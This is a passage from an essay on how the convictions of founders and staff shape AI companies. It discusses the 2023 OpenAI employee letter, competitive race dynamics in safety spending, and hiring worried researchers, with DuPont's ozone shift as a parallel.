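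Staff can also use the same power for other ends. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the 2023 letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86bn, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence may have mattered just as much, but we can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

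### Conviction at the founding or persuasion later

Moral conviction probably influences a company more through the people who found and staff it than through later appeals to executives. Founders choose the company's legal form, hire people who agree with them and keep votes that investors can't take away. Anyone who appeals to executives later has to work with the values those executives already hold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI quickly made a deal. The two companies' founders and staff are a plausible reason for the difference, though OpenAI could also see how refusing had hurt Anthropic.

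But a founder who leaves to build a safer company also creates a competitor. In the economists' model, a founder who cared about strangers' losses as much as her own would buy the $50m safeguard if she had no rival, but not if waiting meant losing $60m to a rival. Two companies run by people like her could both release a model that either would have held back if it had no competitor.

Founders usually answer that someone else would have built the technology anyway, as Altman argued in 2015. That may be right, since Google was already well ahead. But each new founder also has a motive to believe it, and it became more true each time one of them started a company.

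Hiring has a smaller drawback because it doesn't add another company to the race. It also makes later persuasion easier. DuPont's managers had heard outsiders' warnings about the ozone layer for more than a decade, but changed their position after two of their own scientists did the calculations. An AI company that has kept its worried researchers has someone who can do the same, if its leaders will listen.
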